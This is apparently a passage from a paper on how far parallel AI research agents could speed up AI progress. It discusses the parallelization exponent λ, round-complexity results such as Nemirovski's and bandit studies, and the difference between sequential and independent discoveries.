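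A direct test would vary the speed and number of agents separately. One group might have 100 agents and another 10 agents that run ten times as fast, so that both do the same total amount of thinking. Both would have the same model, computing power for experiments and deadline. If λ were 0.5 and thinking were the only constraint, the first group would do 10 times as much effective work as a single ordinary agent, and the second about 32 times as much. If both groups spent most of their time waiting for experiments, their results would be much closer.

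### What theorems about rounds can support

The theorems in earlier sections count rounds for precisely defined problems, so they can't be used to predict how fast AI research will go. Nemirovski's result that huge batches of gradient queries hardly speed up the minimization of some functions with very many variables doesn't rule out a large speedup from parallel research. It concerns the hardest functions of that kind, and AI researchers don't need a method that works on all of them. Finding the largest of a million items takes only four rounds of a million comparisons each, but this doesn't show that AI research could be done in so few rounds, because the experimenter has all the items at the start and researchers often have to invent the next thing to test.

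The growth equation implies that doubling research effort always multiplies the rate of progress by the same factor. Searching an ordered list is a counterexample, because going from a thousand probes per round to two thousand makes the search only about a tenth faster, and each further doubling helps less. So diminishing returns to parallel work need not follow a power law, and a λ measured with ten researchers may be far too high for a million.

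The value of λ can also depend on how often researchers communicate. In the bandit problem that Tao and colleagues studied, the speedup of a team with a fixed deadline corresponds to a λ of about 0.5 with two rounds, 0.75 with four and 0.9 with ten. This supports the argument that AI researchers could have a smaller parallelization penalty than humans because they can share results immediately. But the problem is a search among fixed options, so the result doesn't show that a research company would gain as much.

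The theorems also treat each problem separately, while technological progress involves a long series of problems, some of which arise only after earlier ones are solved. If 20 discoveries each take two rounds, the whole series takes 40 rounds when each discovery depends on the one before, but it can take only two when they are independent. Studying the history of improvements, as Trammell proposes, would help show which case is closer to real AI research.

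The speed of progress depends on how long each round takes as well as on how many rounds are needed. A problem that needs a thousand one-minute rounds takes less than a day, while one that needs three one-year rounds takes three years.
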